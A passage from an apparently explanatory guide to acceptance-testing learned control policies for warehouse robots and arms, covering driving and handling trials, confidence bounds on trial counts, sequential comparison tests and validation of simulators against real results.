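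By this account, TÜV Rheinland approved the test scenarios in advance. Engineers placed standardised objects at set positions around the robot, and in other tests moved objects into its path as it drove. They then added difficulties, including changes of light, flashing beacons and dirt in front of the sensors. For some of these, they ran the test twice, resetting the robot in between, and then a third time without the added difficulty. The third run shows whether the difficulty caused a missed detection or the robot would have missed the object anyway.

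Some test plans had more than 60 tests, and engineers repeated each test point dozens of times by hand. One engineer then spent about two weeks compiling a report of more than 200 pages. After a change to the firmware, detection software or hardware, engineers had to run the whole set again or work out which tests the change affected. With Fennec's cell, Amazon's technicians completed the full set in three days, and the report took hours.

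Fennec makes three criticisms of manual testing that are valid despite its commercial interest. A person who holds the test object also stands in the robot's view, so the robot may be detecting the person rather than the object. Hand placement is approximate, which matters when the test is meant to find the exact edge of the detection area. People also get tired, so later repetitions differ from earlier ones.

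The account does not report how many detections were missed in hand or machine testing, or whether the two methods ever disagreed about a pass. It therefore supports a claim about the speed of testing but shows little about how safe Proteus is. Exact placement also has a drawback that Fennec does not mention. A machine repeats one position unless somebody programs it to vary, whereas hand placement varies by a few centimetres and so tests neighbouring positions by accident.

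*Designing Proteus* (2024), by Texas Instruments, which supplies the robot's processors, adds that Proteus was certified at SIL 2. This grade comes from a different standard and covers about the same range of dangerous failures per hour as performance level d. The paper also describes a "safety bubble" that lets the robot choose another path when a person approaches. A tester should count these path changes separately from protective stops.

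### Driving tests

After the brakes and the protective stop have passed their tests, the policy is tested driving the truck. ISO 3691-4 gives little guidance on this stage, and that may not change soon. ISO has a draft revision dated June 2026, which was open for comment until 9 September. The scope in BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification. Part 4* includes trucks at any level of autonomy but excludes hazards from "self-evolving behaviour or logic", with artificial intelligence as the example. If the exclusion remains in the final text and covers trained policies, a truck could meet the new edition without anyone having tested how its policy drives.

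ASTM's F45 documents cover part of this testing. F3244 is a test method for navigation in a defined area, and F3381 explains how to describe the stationary obstacles in a test so that others can rebuild the course. The reference objects come from F3588, which includes objects typical of warehouses, hospitals, offices and factories, along with the three B56.5 test pieces. ASTM kept this set small by limiting it to characteristics that have interrupted vehicles in the past, and expects to add objects as vehicles improve. NIST lists further F45 projects on docking, impaired communications, environmental conditions and recording a vehicle's position with a video camera and a grid.

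In one possible driving test for the invented warehouse, the tester marks a start and a goal, sets out racks and obstacles according to the scenario list, and fixes cameras above the course. The fleet software sends the robot its goal, as it would in service. At a set point on its route, the robot triggers a dummy on a rail, which crosses its path, approaches it or emerges from behind a rack. The cameras record the positions of the robot and the dummy many times a second, and the safety controller logs every protective stop. The trial ends when the robot reaches the goal, touches something, deadlocks or runs out of time.

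The recordings yield many measures, which answer different questions.

| Measure | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Contacts with a dummy, rack or vehicle | Safety |
| Demands on the protective stop, per encounter | Safety |
| Near misses, at more than 0.5 m/s within 1 metre | Safety |
| Shortest time to collision | Safety |
| Time to the goal, extra distance driven, deadlocks | Efficiency |
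| How close the robot passes when it is moving slowly | Comfort |
| Sudden changes of speed or direction | Comfort, and safety if the load can shift |
| How far a person has to step aside | Comfort, and the person's own efficiency |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a robot and a person are 3 metres apart and approach each other at 1.5 metres per second each, the time to collision is 1 second. With the braking figures above, the robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop from that speed. The encounter is therefore dangerous even if the person steps aside in time, but it would be rated harmless on distance alone.

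The tester should judge these measures separately, as with deliveries and collisions. A slow, overly cautious policy may have excellent safety figures but still block an aisle every hour. A robot that passes workers at 0.3 metres per second with 40 centimetres to spare is unlikely to hurt them, but they may start walking in the forklift lane to avoid it, and trials on the course will not record that hazard.

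### Rehearsed courses and attentive pedestrians

Driving tests mislead most easily when the supplier knows the course. A supplier may spend weeks adjusting the robot in the same mock aisle, and a learned policy may then memorize where the dolly stands and when the dummy moves. This can happen without cheating, because recordings from the course go into the next round of training as the newest data available.

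The buyer can guard against rehearsal by keeping some layouts secret and choosing among them on the morning of the test. Running the rehearsed layout and several new ones on the same day also helps. Suppose the policy triggers the protective stop in 2 of 200 encounters on the familiar course and in 14 of 200 on the new ones. The second figure is a better guide to performance next year, when the warehouse will have moved some of its racks.

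Dummies are the safe choice for fast or sudden crossings, but they can't show how a robot and a person negotiate a narrow aisle, so slow trials with human volunteers are worthwhile once the protective stop has passed its tests. Volunteers know that a robot is coming, watch it, and usually make way. Workers who have shared a floor with robots for months may look at a handheld scanner instead, so the tester should ask volunteers to walk past without looking, stop halfway, turn back and hold a conversation in the aisle. If a volunteer steps aside to avoid contact, the tester should record that as an event, because otherwise the trial would be counted as a success for the policy.

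### An arm on a moving base

A mobile robot with an arm needs tests that neither a mobile base nor an arm needs alone. If the base drives at 1.0 metre per second while the arm reaches forward at the same speed relative to the base, the gripper approaches a person at 2.0 metres per second. Using the dry-floor figures, the base needs 0.53 metres to stop. The arm adds 0.3 metres if it reacts in the same 0.2 seconds and slows at 5 metres per second squared. A protective field designed for the base alone would be too short by that 0.3 metres plus the distance the arm already extends in front of the base.

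Marvel and Bostelman found that the standards of 2013 did not cover this combined speed. They also found gaps where the arm and the base had separate controllers. An emergency stop on one might not stop the other, the two could require incompatible responses, and one could restart while the other was still paused. Such machines now have their own standard, R15.08, but the physical tests remain simple and worth doing. The tester triggers a stop from the arm while the base is moving, then from the base while the arm is moving, then from both at once. The robot passes if both parts reach a safe state every time and neither moves again until someone has cleared the cause.

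### Handling tests and what 99% means

An arm that makes 600 picks an hour with 99% success fails six times an hour, or once every ten minutes. If each failure stops the arm for 3 minutes while a worker frees it, every hour of picking adds 18 minutes of downtime, and the real rate drops from 600 picks an hour to about 460. The arm would need 99.83% success to fail only once an hour, and 99.98% to fail once in an eight-hour shift.

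Published success rates are a poor guide to whether an arm will reach such figures. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered hands. He found a success criterion for 98 of them, no two the same, and the number of trials behind a reported rate for only 70. These counts are minimums, because the survey may have missed values that the papers reported. One method counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, and another if it held the object for half a second in simulation. Most warehouse arms use suction cups or simple grippers, which the survey covers only for comparison, but these differences can arise with any gripper.

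Holding an object for a long time is not always enough either. One of the surveyed papers points out that a hand can grip a hammer firmly by the head and then be unable to use it. In a warehouse, an arm could hold a carton securely but cover the barcode, so that scanners cannot read it.

### Objects and starting positions

The tester chooses objects from the goods that the arm will handle, grouped by size, weight, stiffness and wrapping. The supplier may see and practise with some of them, and the buyer withholds the rest until the day of the test. For the invented warehouse, suppose the arm succeeds in 99% of picks with 40 familiar products and 93% with 40 withheld ones. If new products make up a tenth of the picks, the expected success rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 93% = 98.4%, so the arm would fail almost ten times an hour instead of six.

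Held-out objects lose their value once the supplier has seen the results. Suppose a supplier keeps failing the test and changing the policy, and ends up testing ten versions on the same objects with 100 picks each. If every version has a true success rate of 95%, the best score will typically be about 98%, by luck alone. If the supplier also trains on the failed objects, the score can rise further without the arm improving on any others. A retest therefore needs new objects from the same groups, and the report should include every attempt.

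Starting positions affect the result as much as the objects do. In the work that Abuelsamen surveyed, one method for turning an object within the hand performed worse as the hand pointed in less favourable directions. A tester can draw the starting positions at random before the test, including some where cartons lean, touch the wall of the bin or lie partly under others. To reproduce a position, the operator adjusts the objects until the live camera picture matches a photograph of the intended arrangement.

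### Blind comparison

Buyers often need to compare two policies, such as an old version and its update. The comparison is fairer if both policies face the same starting arrangements and a computer picks at random which one goes first each time. Running one in the morning and the other in the afternoon is unreliable, because suction cups wear, the light changes and the operator gets better at arranging the objects.

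The people who arrange the objects and score the trials should not know which policy is running. Someone who wants the new policy to win may turn a carton's smooth side towards the gripper without noticing, or pass a doubtful placement. Blinding can fail if the new policy moves in a recognisable way. In that case, a second person can score photographs of the final positions, which don't show how the arm moved.

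The acceptance threshold for the arm still has to be an absolute figure, because the policy that does better in a comparison under the same conditions may not be good enough.

### Scoring by stage

A single success rate hides where the arm fails. Suppose an arm in the invented warehouse makes 1,000 picks and fails in ten of them:

| Stage | Failures in 1,000 picks | Failures per hour at 600 picks |
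|---|---|---|
| Chooses the right item | 2 | 1.2 |
| Grips it | 5 | 3.0 |
| Carries it without dropping it | 1 | 0.6 |
| Places it undamaged and within the overhang limit | 2 | 1.2 |

Half the failures are failed grips, but these may be the least serious because the arm can often try again. A wrong item may go unnoticed until a customer opens the parcel. Dropping an item is the only failure in which something could fall on someone. A buyer could reasonably accept more failed grips than this and still reject the arm because it drops items.

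Stage scores can also help locate a fault. Abuelsamen cites *Dynamic Handover*, in which one robot hand throws objects to another. The catching hand touched the object more often than it caught it, and the paper attributes the difference partly to difficulty grasping the object.

Some evaluators give partial credit, such as half a point for a lifted carton that never reaches the shelf. This helps developers see progress, but it is risky in acceptance testing because many half-successes can add up to a respectable score. Abuelsamen also objects that another team cannot repeat a test scored with a loose rubric, whereas it can repeat one defined by a distance, a duration and a number of trials. Each stage should therefore have measurable thresholds, as the whole task does. For example, "lifted" could mean held at least 10 centimetres above the bin for 2 seconds.

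The tester should decide when to measure the result, for instance by setting a fixed time limit. *Visual Dexterity*, another method in Abuelsamen's survey, measured the error in the object's orientation when the controller predicted that it had finished. That is a sensible way to study the controller, but in an acceptance test it would let the policy choose when it is judged.

### Resets that help the robot

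An operator usually puts the objects back between trials, but in service the arm has to work with the disorder left by its earlier picks. A failed grip may push a carton into a corner or tear its wrapping, which makes the next attempt harder. If the operator tidies the bin after each failure, the test leaves out these harder attempts.

The simplest remedy is to test whole bins as well as single picks. The arm must empty a full bin of 40 items with no resets, and the tester counts each human touch as an intervention. An arm may succeed in 99% of single picks and still need help with most bins, because the last few items lie flat against the walls. Even if each pick independently had a 99% chance of success, the arm would empty only about 67% of bins (0.99⁴⁰) without a failure.

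### Contact forces, drops and damage

There are two main ways to protect people who can reach the arm. Marvel and Bostelman describe speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the arm as a person comes near, and power and force limiting, which keeps a collision mild enough to avoid injury. ISO/TS 15066 gives guidance on both.

To test force limiting, the tester drives the arm into an instrument with a spring and padding that imitate a part of the body, and measures the peak force and pressure. The arm passes if both stay below the limits for that part of the body. The tester can repeat the fastest movement in a scripted arm's program, but a learned policy may later produce a different movement, so its arm needs to be tested at the highest speed that the safety controller permits, whatever the policy commands. If the arm is carrying a heavy box, a corner of the box concentrates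 the force on a small area and can exceed a pressure limit that the bare gripper meets easily.

Faster arms depend on separation monitoring. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes a fenceless arm with a top speed of 10 metres per second, a reach of 900 millimetres and a payload of 5 kilograms. The arm detects objects within its range and adjusts its speed. The company says the Finnish certifier SGS Fimko certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety features at performance level d.

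At 10 metres per second, the arm would cross its whole reach in 0.09 seconds. If its reaction time were 50 milliseconds (an invented figure), it would travel half a metre before it began to brake. Safety therefore depends mostly on how early the arm detects a person and how far it has slowed by the time they are within reach. Mantis sells the arm, and the announcement does not give stopping distances or describe the certifier's tests, so a buyer should ask for the distances measured with the heaviest load and the arm fully extended. The certificate covers the arm as a product, so the buyer still has to test it with the actual gripper, goods and surroundings.

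Testers should count drops separately and record the weight of each dropped item and the height it fell from. Someone also has to inspect the goods for damage afterwards, because a crushed corner or a burst bag inside an intact carton looks like a success on camera. Small shock recorders packed in a few test cartons can detect impacts that leave no mark.

### Misunderstood instructions

A robot arm that takes written or spoken instructions can handle an item perfectly and still not do what it was told. To check for this, the tester keeps the scene fixed and changes only the instruction. With a red box on the left and a blue box on the right, the arm should pick a different box for "take the red one" and "take the one on the right". If it takes the red box both times, it may have learned that people usually want the red box, so its success with the first instruction is not evidence that it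 followed the instruction.

The test instructions should include different wordings of the same request, instructions with "not" or "except", and requests that the arm can't carry out. If somebody asks for a green box and there is none, the arm passes if it stops or asks, and fails if it delivers a blue one. The instructions should also include unsafe requests, such as placing a carton on a full shelf. The tester should collect real instructions from the warehouse's staff, with their abbreviations and spelling mistakes, and withhold some from the supplier, as with the objects.

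## How many trials are enough

A policy that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of getting through 20 trials without a failure, so a perfect score in 20 trials can come from a fairly poor policy. To calculate a 95% confidence bound, the tester finds the highest failure rate at which a result at least this good would still have a 5% chance of occurring.

If the trials are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the zero-failure formula:

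n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

For p = 95% the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 faultless trials.

When some trials fail, the tester can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. With k failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value q for which

Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of k or fewer failures, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. The lower bound on the success rate is 1 − q. The common bell-curve approximation works badly when almost every trial succeeds. For example, after 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a success rate of 100% with no uncertainty.

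| Success rate to support, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These are one-sided bounds, which suit acceptance testing because the buyer is only worried that the policy is worse than it looks. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, so its lower limit is lower. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the one-sided bound is 86.1% and the two-sided one is 83.2%, so a contract should specify which one applies.

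Good policies can easily fail a zero-failure test. A policy that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure, although it fails half as often as a 99% claim allows. The supplier can therefore reasonably ask for a longer test that allows a few failures, as long as both sides agree on it before the first trial.

### Small tests and comparisons

Robotics papers rarely report tests of this size. Abuelsamen found 39 papers on robot hands that state how many real-world trials each success rate is based on. The median was 15 and the most common number was 10. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the 95% interval with 10 trials extends about 30 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50%, and about 19 points for one near 90%. The paper recommends at least 100 trials for a claim about a single task.

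Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. The usual approximation for the number of trials per policy is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and m is their average. The factor 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies to 5%. The factor 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, or 712 in total. At five minutes per trial, that would take 59 hours.

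Testing both policies on the same starting arrangements can reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen calculates that if the policies get different results on 30% of the arrangements, 57 matched pairs are enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 70% one, compared with 93 trials per policy without matching. If the results differ on 50%, matching does not reduce the number of trials. The papers he surveyed do not report how often the policies' results differ, so a tester would have to estimate it from a small preliminary test.

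### Rates per hour

For events that can happen at any moment, such as injuries, the tester counts hours instead of trials. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rate × T). Setting this to 0.05 gives:

upper bound on the rate = 3.0 ÷ T

By this formula, the invented warehouse needs 7.2 million robot-hours without an injury, or 30 years of the fleet's work, to support a claim that it meets its target of one injuring contact per 2.4 million robot-hours. If one injury occurred, the requirement would rise to 11.4 million hours, or 47 years. Even a fleet with half the target rate would have only a 22% chance of completing the 30 years without an injury.

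The limit of 0.02 demands on the protective stop per robot-hour is much easier to test. In 500 robot-hours, a policy exactly at the limit would cause 10 demands on average, and the tester can accept a policy that causes at most 4. A policy at half the permitted rate would pass this test 44% of the time. In 2,000 robot-hours, which the fleet completes in 40 hours, the tester can accept up to 29 demands. A policy at half the permitted rate would then pass 98% of the time.

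Dividing the injury target between the policy and the stop reduces testing time only if demands on the stop are produced on purpose. The stop is allowed to fail in one of 48,000 demands, so the test needs about 144,000 demands without a failure. At 0.02 demands per robot-hour, collecting them in service would again take 7.2 million hours. A test rig that produced one a minute would take 100 days of continuous running, but its demands would have to be as difficult as the ones the policy causes.

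### Why testing alone falls short

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that statistical testing of such software would take an impossible amount of time. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a typical target for critical aircraft functions, takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The paper also examined running several separately written programs together. The combined failure rate is very low if the programs fail independently, but testing can't confirm independence at such low rates. A warehouse has the same problem if it relies on a policy and a protective stop not failing in the same situations.

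Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that after t hours without a failure, an assessor with no earlier opinion should give even odds of another t hours without one. More generally, the chance of s further failure-free hours is t ÷ (t + s). After an injury-free month in the warehouse, or 20,000 robot-hours, this assessor would put the chance of ten more injury-free years at less than 1%.

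*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

These results mean that a claim about very rare harm also needs other support, such as a proof, an analysis of the design, or tests that sample dangerous situations more often and correct for this by importance sampling. The results do not imply that the robots or cars are dangerous.

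### How much prior evidence can save

Bayesian methods combine such evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a probability that the robots are safe enough and updates it as failure-free hours accumulate. If the starting probability is optimistic, it may affect the conclusion more than the test results do. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Littlewood, Strigini and others helped to develop, reduce this risk by requiring only a limited statement of the assessor's beliefs and calculating the worst result consistent with it.

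Suppose the assessor of the invented warehouse has studied the design, the brake tests and the record of the same protective stop on other robots. From this evidence, the assessor believes with probability θ that the injury rate is at most a tenth of the target, and has no opinion about how the remaining probability is spread. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly a tenth of the target or just above the target, where it is hardest to rule out. After T hours without an injury, the probability that the robots meet the target is then at least

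θe^(−0.1x) ÷ [θe^(−0.1x) + (1 − θ)e^(−x)], where x = target rate × T

| Initial belief that the rate is at most a tenth of the target | Injury-free robot-hours to reach 95% | Years of the fleet's work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9 million | 33 |
| 80% | 4.2 million | 17 |
| 90% | 2.0 million | 8 |

Strong prior evidence therefore saves many years, but even an assessor who starts at 90% has to wait eight years. One who starts at 50% needs slightly more hours than the ordinary bound requires. The 95% here is also a degree of belief, whereas the 95% in the ordinary bound is how often the method is right.

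The form of the initial belief matters as much as its strength. If the assessor's only initial belief is 80% confidence that the robots meet the target, injury-free hours do not raise the confidence that can be guaranteed. All of that 80% could belong to an injury rate exactly at the target, which the hours cannot distinguish from one just above it. To raise the guaranteed confidence, the assessor needs evidence that the rate is well below the target. After a policy update, the assessor also has to justify carrying over both the belief and the hours, because the new policy may place different demands on the stop.

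### Stopping early without fooling yourself

Testers naturally look at results as they arrive. Suppose a supplier has to support a 95% success rate and plans 59 trials. One trial fails, so the supplier extends the test to 93 trials, for which the table allows one failure. After a second failure, the supplier extends it to 124. Each plan is valid by itself, but together they give a policy with a true success rate of exactly 95% three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from the intended 5% to 9.3%.

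A sequential test allows for these looks from the start. For a single policy, the tester can keep an evidence score that starts at 1. To test whether the success rate is above 95%, the tester multiplies the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.95 after each success and by 0.01 ÷ 0.05 after each failure, and accepts the policy if the score ever reaches 20. If the true rate is 95% or lower, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A policy that never fails passes after 73 trials instead of 59. In exchange for the 14 extra trials, the tester can look after every trial and continue after a failure.

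*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies. The tester first chooses the permitted error and the maximum number of trials. Before the trials begin, a program calculates which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each point. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials to keep the total within the limit. If the evidence is still weak after the last trial, the test is inconclusive.

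The number of trials saved depends mostly on how much the success rates differ. In one experiment, two robot arms folded a towel under two versions of a policy from the same training run. The versions succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 of the 50, depending on the maximum chosen in advance. The later version's average error in imitating the demonstrations was only about a sixth lower, so that error was a poor predictor of success. In another experiment, a policy put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials when a fifth of the scenes were meant to contain distracting objects, and in 59% when two fifths were. STEP's result was inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of that size would require allowing up to 500 trials for each condition.

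Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods and 1,500 for the fixed plan. The paper's headline reduction in trials of up to 32% is relative to the earlier sequential methods. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary fixed-size test repeated after every trial declared false winners more often than its nominal 5% rate.

### Scores finer than pass or fail

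A failed trial in which the arm completed five of six steps contains more information than the word "failure". Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this information in a sequential test called N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies the evidence by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The method chooses the weight ξ, which lies between 0 and 1, from earlier trials only. For a 5% error limit, the test declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20. With a constant ξ of 0.5, this could happen after eight pairs in which the new policy succeeded completely and the old one failed completely, because the evidence would then be 1.5⁸, or about 25.6.

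They applied the method to existing results from a study of pretrained robot policies, which scored each task with six to eight levels of partial credit. The trial counts below are totals for both policies.

| Test | Simulation, five tasks | Real robots, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, on success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, on partial credit | 598 | 286 |

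Partial credit needed 70% fewer simulated trials and 43% fewer real ones than the fixed plan. However, it measures progress, and a policy that completes more steps may not finish the task more often. When real robots cut an apple, N-SCORE detected a difference in progress after 29 trials per policy, while none of the tests based on success or failure detected a difference in 50. Finer scores are useful for choosing between two versions during development, but a buyer who pays for delivered cartons still needs a bound on deliveries.

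The 5% error limit in these tests means that a new policy that is no better has at most a 5% chance of being declared better. One theorem in the 2026 paper instead presents the limit as the chance that a policy declared better is actually no better, which its proof does not support. Suppose only 10 of 100 updates are real improvements, and the test detects 80% of them. It would declare about 8 real winners and up to 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the declared winners could be false.

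### Trials that depend on one another

All these formulas assume independent trials, but trials on the same day share the same light, floor, operator and worn suction cups. If one fails, others in that session are more likely to fail too. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per session and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same session. For 300 trials in 10 sessions with a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the trials are equivalent to about 300 ÷ 3.9 = 77 independent ones. If all 300 succeed, they support a success rate of at least about 96%, rather than the 99% that 300 independent trials would support.

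More trials in the same ten sessions would help very little, because with this correlation no session can be equivalent to more than 10 independent trials. Spreading the 300 trials over 60 sessions of five would make them equivalent to 214 independent trials. The tester has to estimate the correlation from earlier tests or assume a cautious value, because a test without failures can't show whether failures cluster.

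Trials depend on each other most when nobody resets the scene between them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, recommends against counting jobs as independent observations. It suggests using the whole run as the statistical unit or correcting for the dependence, though it cautions that corrections can be unreliable with few runs. Testing the arm that has to empty a bin of 40 items on 10 bins therefore gives 10 observations of emptying a bin, not 400 independent picks.

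Repeating trials with the same objects causes a similar problem because, as Abuelsamen points out, the precision of a claim about unseen objects depends mainly on how many objects were tested. For 100 trials, five with each of 20 objects, he puts the uncertainty at about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 93 objects.

### Choosing, pooling and discarding

Training produces many saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and the developer has to pick one. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes how the reward in reinforcement learning keeps fluctuating after training has levelled off. Developers then usually choose a checkpoint by trial and error on the robot. This is a sensible way to find a good policy, but the winning score is partly luck, as with the ten versions tested on the same objects. The developer should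 choose with one set of trials and calculate the bound from a fresh set. Alternatively, the developer can apply a stricter bound to every candidate. With ten candidates, each would then need 528 faultless trials, instead of 299, to support a 99% claim.

Pooling trials across categories can hide a weak category behind a strong one. Suppose a policy passes all 200 trials in open aisles and 18 of 20 at blind corners. The pooled success rate is 99.1%, but the corner trials alone support a claim of only about 72% success. Pooling can also skew comparisons between policies if one runs more of the easy tasks. *SHAPE* (2026) avoids this by comparing robot-hand policies within each task and then combining those comparisons. It also pools each policy's 60 trials for an overall interval, but every policy ran 20 trials on each of the three tasks, so the mix is the same.

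A tester who reports many bounds should also expect some to be wrong. In Abuelsamen's example, testing 12 methods on 7 measures produces 84 intervals. At 95% confidence, about four will miss the true value even if every test is perfect. A buyer who requires separate bounds for many categories can set a stricter confidence level for each bound.

Discarding trials is most misleading when someone chooses which ones to discard after seeing the results. Three failures in 300 trials support a claimed success rate of at least about 97.4%. If the supplier blames all three on a flickering lamp and removes them, the remaining 297 successes appear to support 99%. The lamp may really have caused the failures, but the supplier would then also have to remove the successes recorded under the same lamp. Warehouses have flickering lamps too, so the failures are relevant to how the robot will perform there.

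Some exclusions are justified. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) removed 5 of its 200 simulated scenarios because they registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5% from them. The paper stated the rule, excluded the same five scenarios from every reported evaluation, and gave results out of 195. Removing these scenarios lowered the reported scores, whereas removing the three lamp failures would raise them.

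### Only the conditions sampled

A confidence bound accounts for chance variation in the sampled trials, but not for conditions the trials didn't include. If an arm picks 299 dry cartons without a failure in May, the lower bound of 99% on its success rate applies only to that version of the policy, handling similar dry cartons in similar warehouse conditions. It doesn't cover the damp cartons that arrive in November, and testing another 10,000 dry cartons wouldn't change that.

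The mix of conditions in the trials also has to match the mix in deployment, since a larger share of encounters at blind corners raises the overall failure rate of an unchanged policy. If new racks create more corners, a bound that was correct for the old layout may no longer hold. The tester can recalculate the overall rate for the new mix if the original report gives separate results for corners and aisles, but needs new trials to measure how the policy behaves at a kind of corner the old layout did not have.

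## Simulation as evidence

A tester can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, including near collisions that would be dangerous to stage with a real robot. But 10,000 simulated trials give a precise estimate only of how the policy performs in the simulator. Before using that estimate in a claim about a real warehouse, the tester has to measure how much simulated results differ from real ones.

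### What simulators reproduce and what they leave out

A physics simulator uses equations to calculate motion in small time steps. An engineer enters the shapes, weights and friction of the robot and its surroundings. A scanned replica, or digital twin, adds the measured layout and appearance of a real site to the simulator. A learned video world model is a neural network that takes a camera image and the robot's next movements and generates the images the camera would probably record, without using equations of motion.

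| | Physics simulator | Scanned replica | Video world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Calculated approximately, from values that someone has to measure | The same, since a scan records shape and colour but not weight or grip | Imitated from videos, so objects may appear from nowhere or float |
| Sensor noise | Only what the engineer adds | Only what the engineer adds | Similar to the cameras in the training videos |
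| Glare | Often simplified | Often fixed as it was during the scan | Realistic in appearance, but not necessarily right for the site |
| People | Follow a script or a simple rule | Follow a script or a simple rule | Imitate people in the training videos |

In simulations of robot arms, contact causes the most trouble. Abuelsamen describes a comparison in which engineers looked for the largest time step at which each of four physics engines could keep a small object in a simulated hand. That time step differed between engines by a factor of up to 500. The engineers had written one of the engines and used simplified shapes, so the comparison is a poor guide to which engine is best, but it shows how much a simulated grasp can depend on the software. Many engines also simplify friction so that it depends on the direction in which a carton slides. Others fill in hollow shapes, so a gripper may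 be unable to enter the handle of a simulated crate even though the picture shows an opening.

A simulation package may now offer several physics engines and contact solvers, so its name alone does not identify the physics used. A supplier should also state the engine, the solver and the time step.

Simulator errors matter less for driving on a flat floor, but braking still depends on friction. With the earlier braking figures, a simulator set for a dry floor would show a robot travelling at 2.0 metres per second stopping before it reached a person 2 metres away. On a damp floor, the real robot would hit the person at about 0.9 metres per second.

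Simulated people can make a policy look much safer than it is. Suppose the policy in the invented warehouse sometimes brakes late. Simulated pickers step aside in 90% of those encounters, but real pickers, who have learned that robots stop for them, do so in only 45%. The share of late-braking encounters that require the protective stop is then 10% in simulation and 55% in the warehouse.

### Validating a simulator for one use

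A tester validates a simulator for a stated use, such as ranking carton-picking policies or estimating demands per encounter at blind corners. For evidence, the tester pairs each real trial with a simulated one that uses the same policy version, objects, starting positions and success rule.

Average success rates can match even when the results of individual trials differ. Suppose an arm succeeds in 90 of 100 real trials and in 90 of the 100 matching simulated ones. If the simulated failures all happen in different trials from the real ones, the simulator reproduced none of the real failures, and the averages match by coincidence. The tester should count separately the pairs that succeed only in simulation and those that succeed only in reality. Repeating some real trials from the same start also helps, because their results may vary, and then no simulator could match all of them.

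A buyer who only wants to choose between policies needs the simulator to put them in the right order. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly it gets the order wrong:

MMRV = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × v(i, j)

n is the number of policies, and R is a policy's real success rate. The factor v(i, j) is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real success rate among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Ranking errors therefore count more when the policies' real success rates are further apart.

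Studies usually report Pearson's correlation, r, as well. It is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. A high r can still hide a bad ranking, as these invented figures show:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 5% | 70% | 72% | 74% | 76% | 78% |
| Simulated success | 5% | 78% | 76% | 74% | 72% | 70% |

The correlation is 0.98, almost entirely because policy A performs very poorly in both simulation and real tests. Yet the simulator reverses the order of the other five policies, so a buyer who relied on it would choose B, the worst of those five in real tests. The MMRV is (0 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 8) ÷ 6 = 5.3 percentage points, or 0.053.

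The simulator should also make policies fail for the same reasons as the real world does. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real arm, using five vision-language-action models and nine table-top tasks. It measured how much each kind of change reduced success, on a scale from 0 for the least damaging change to 1 for the most damaging. These are averages over the five models:

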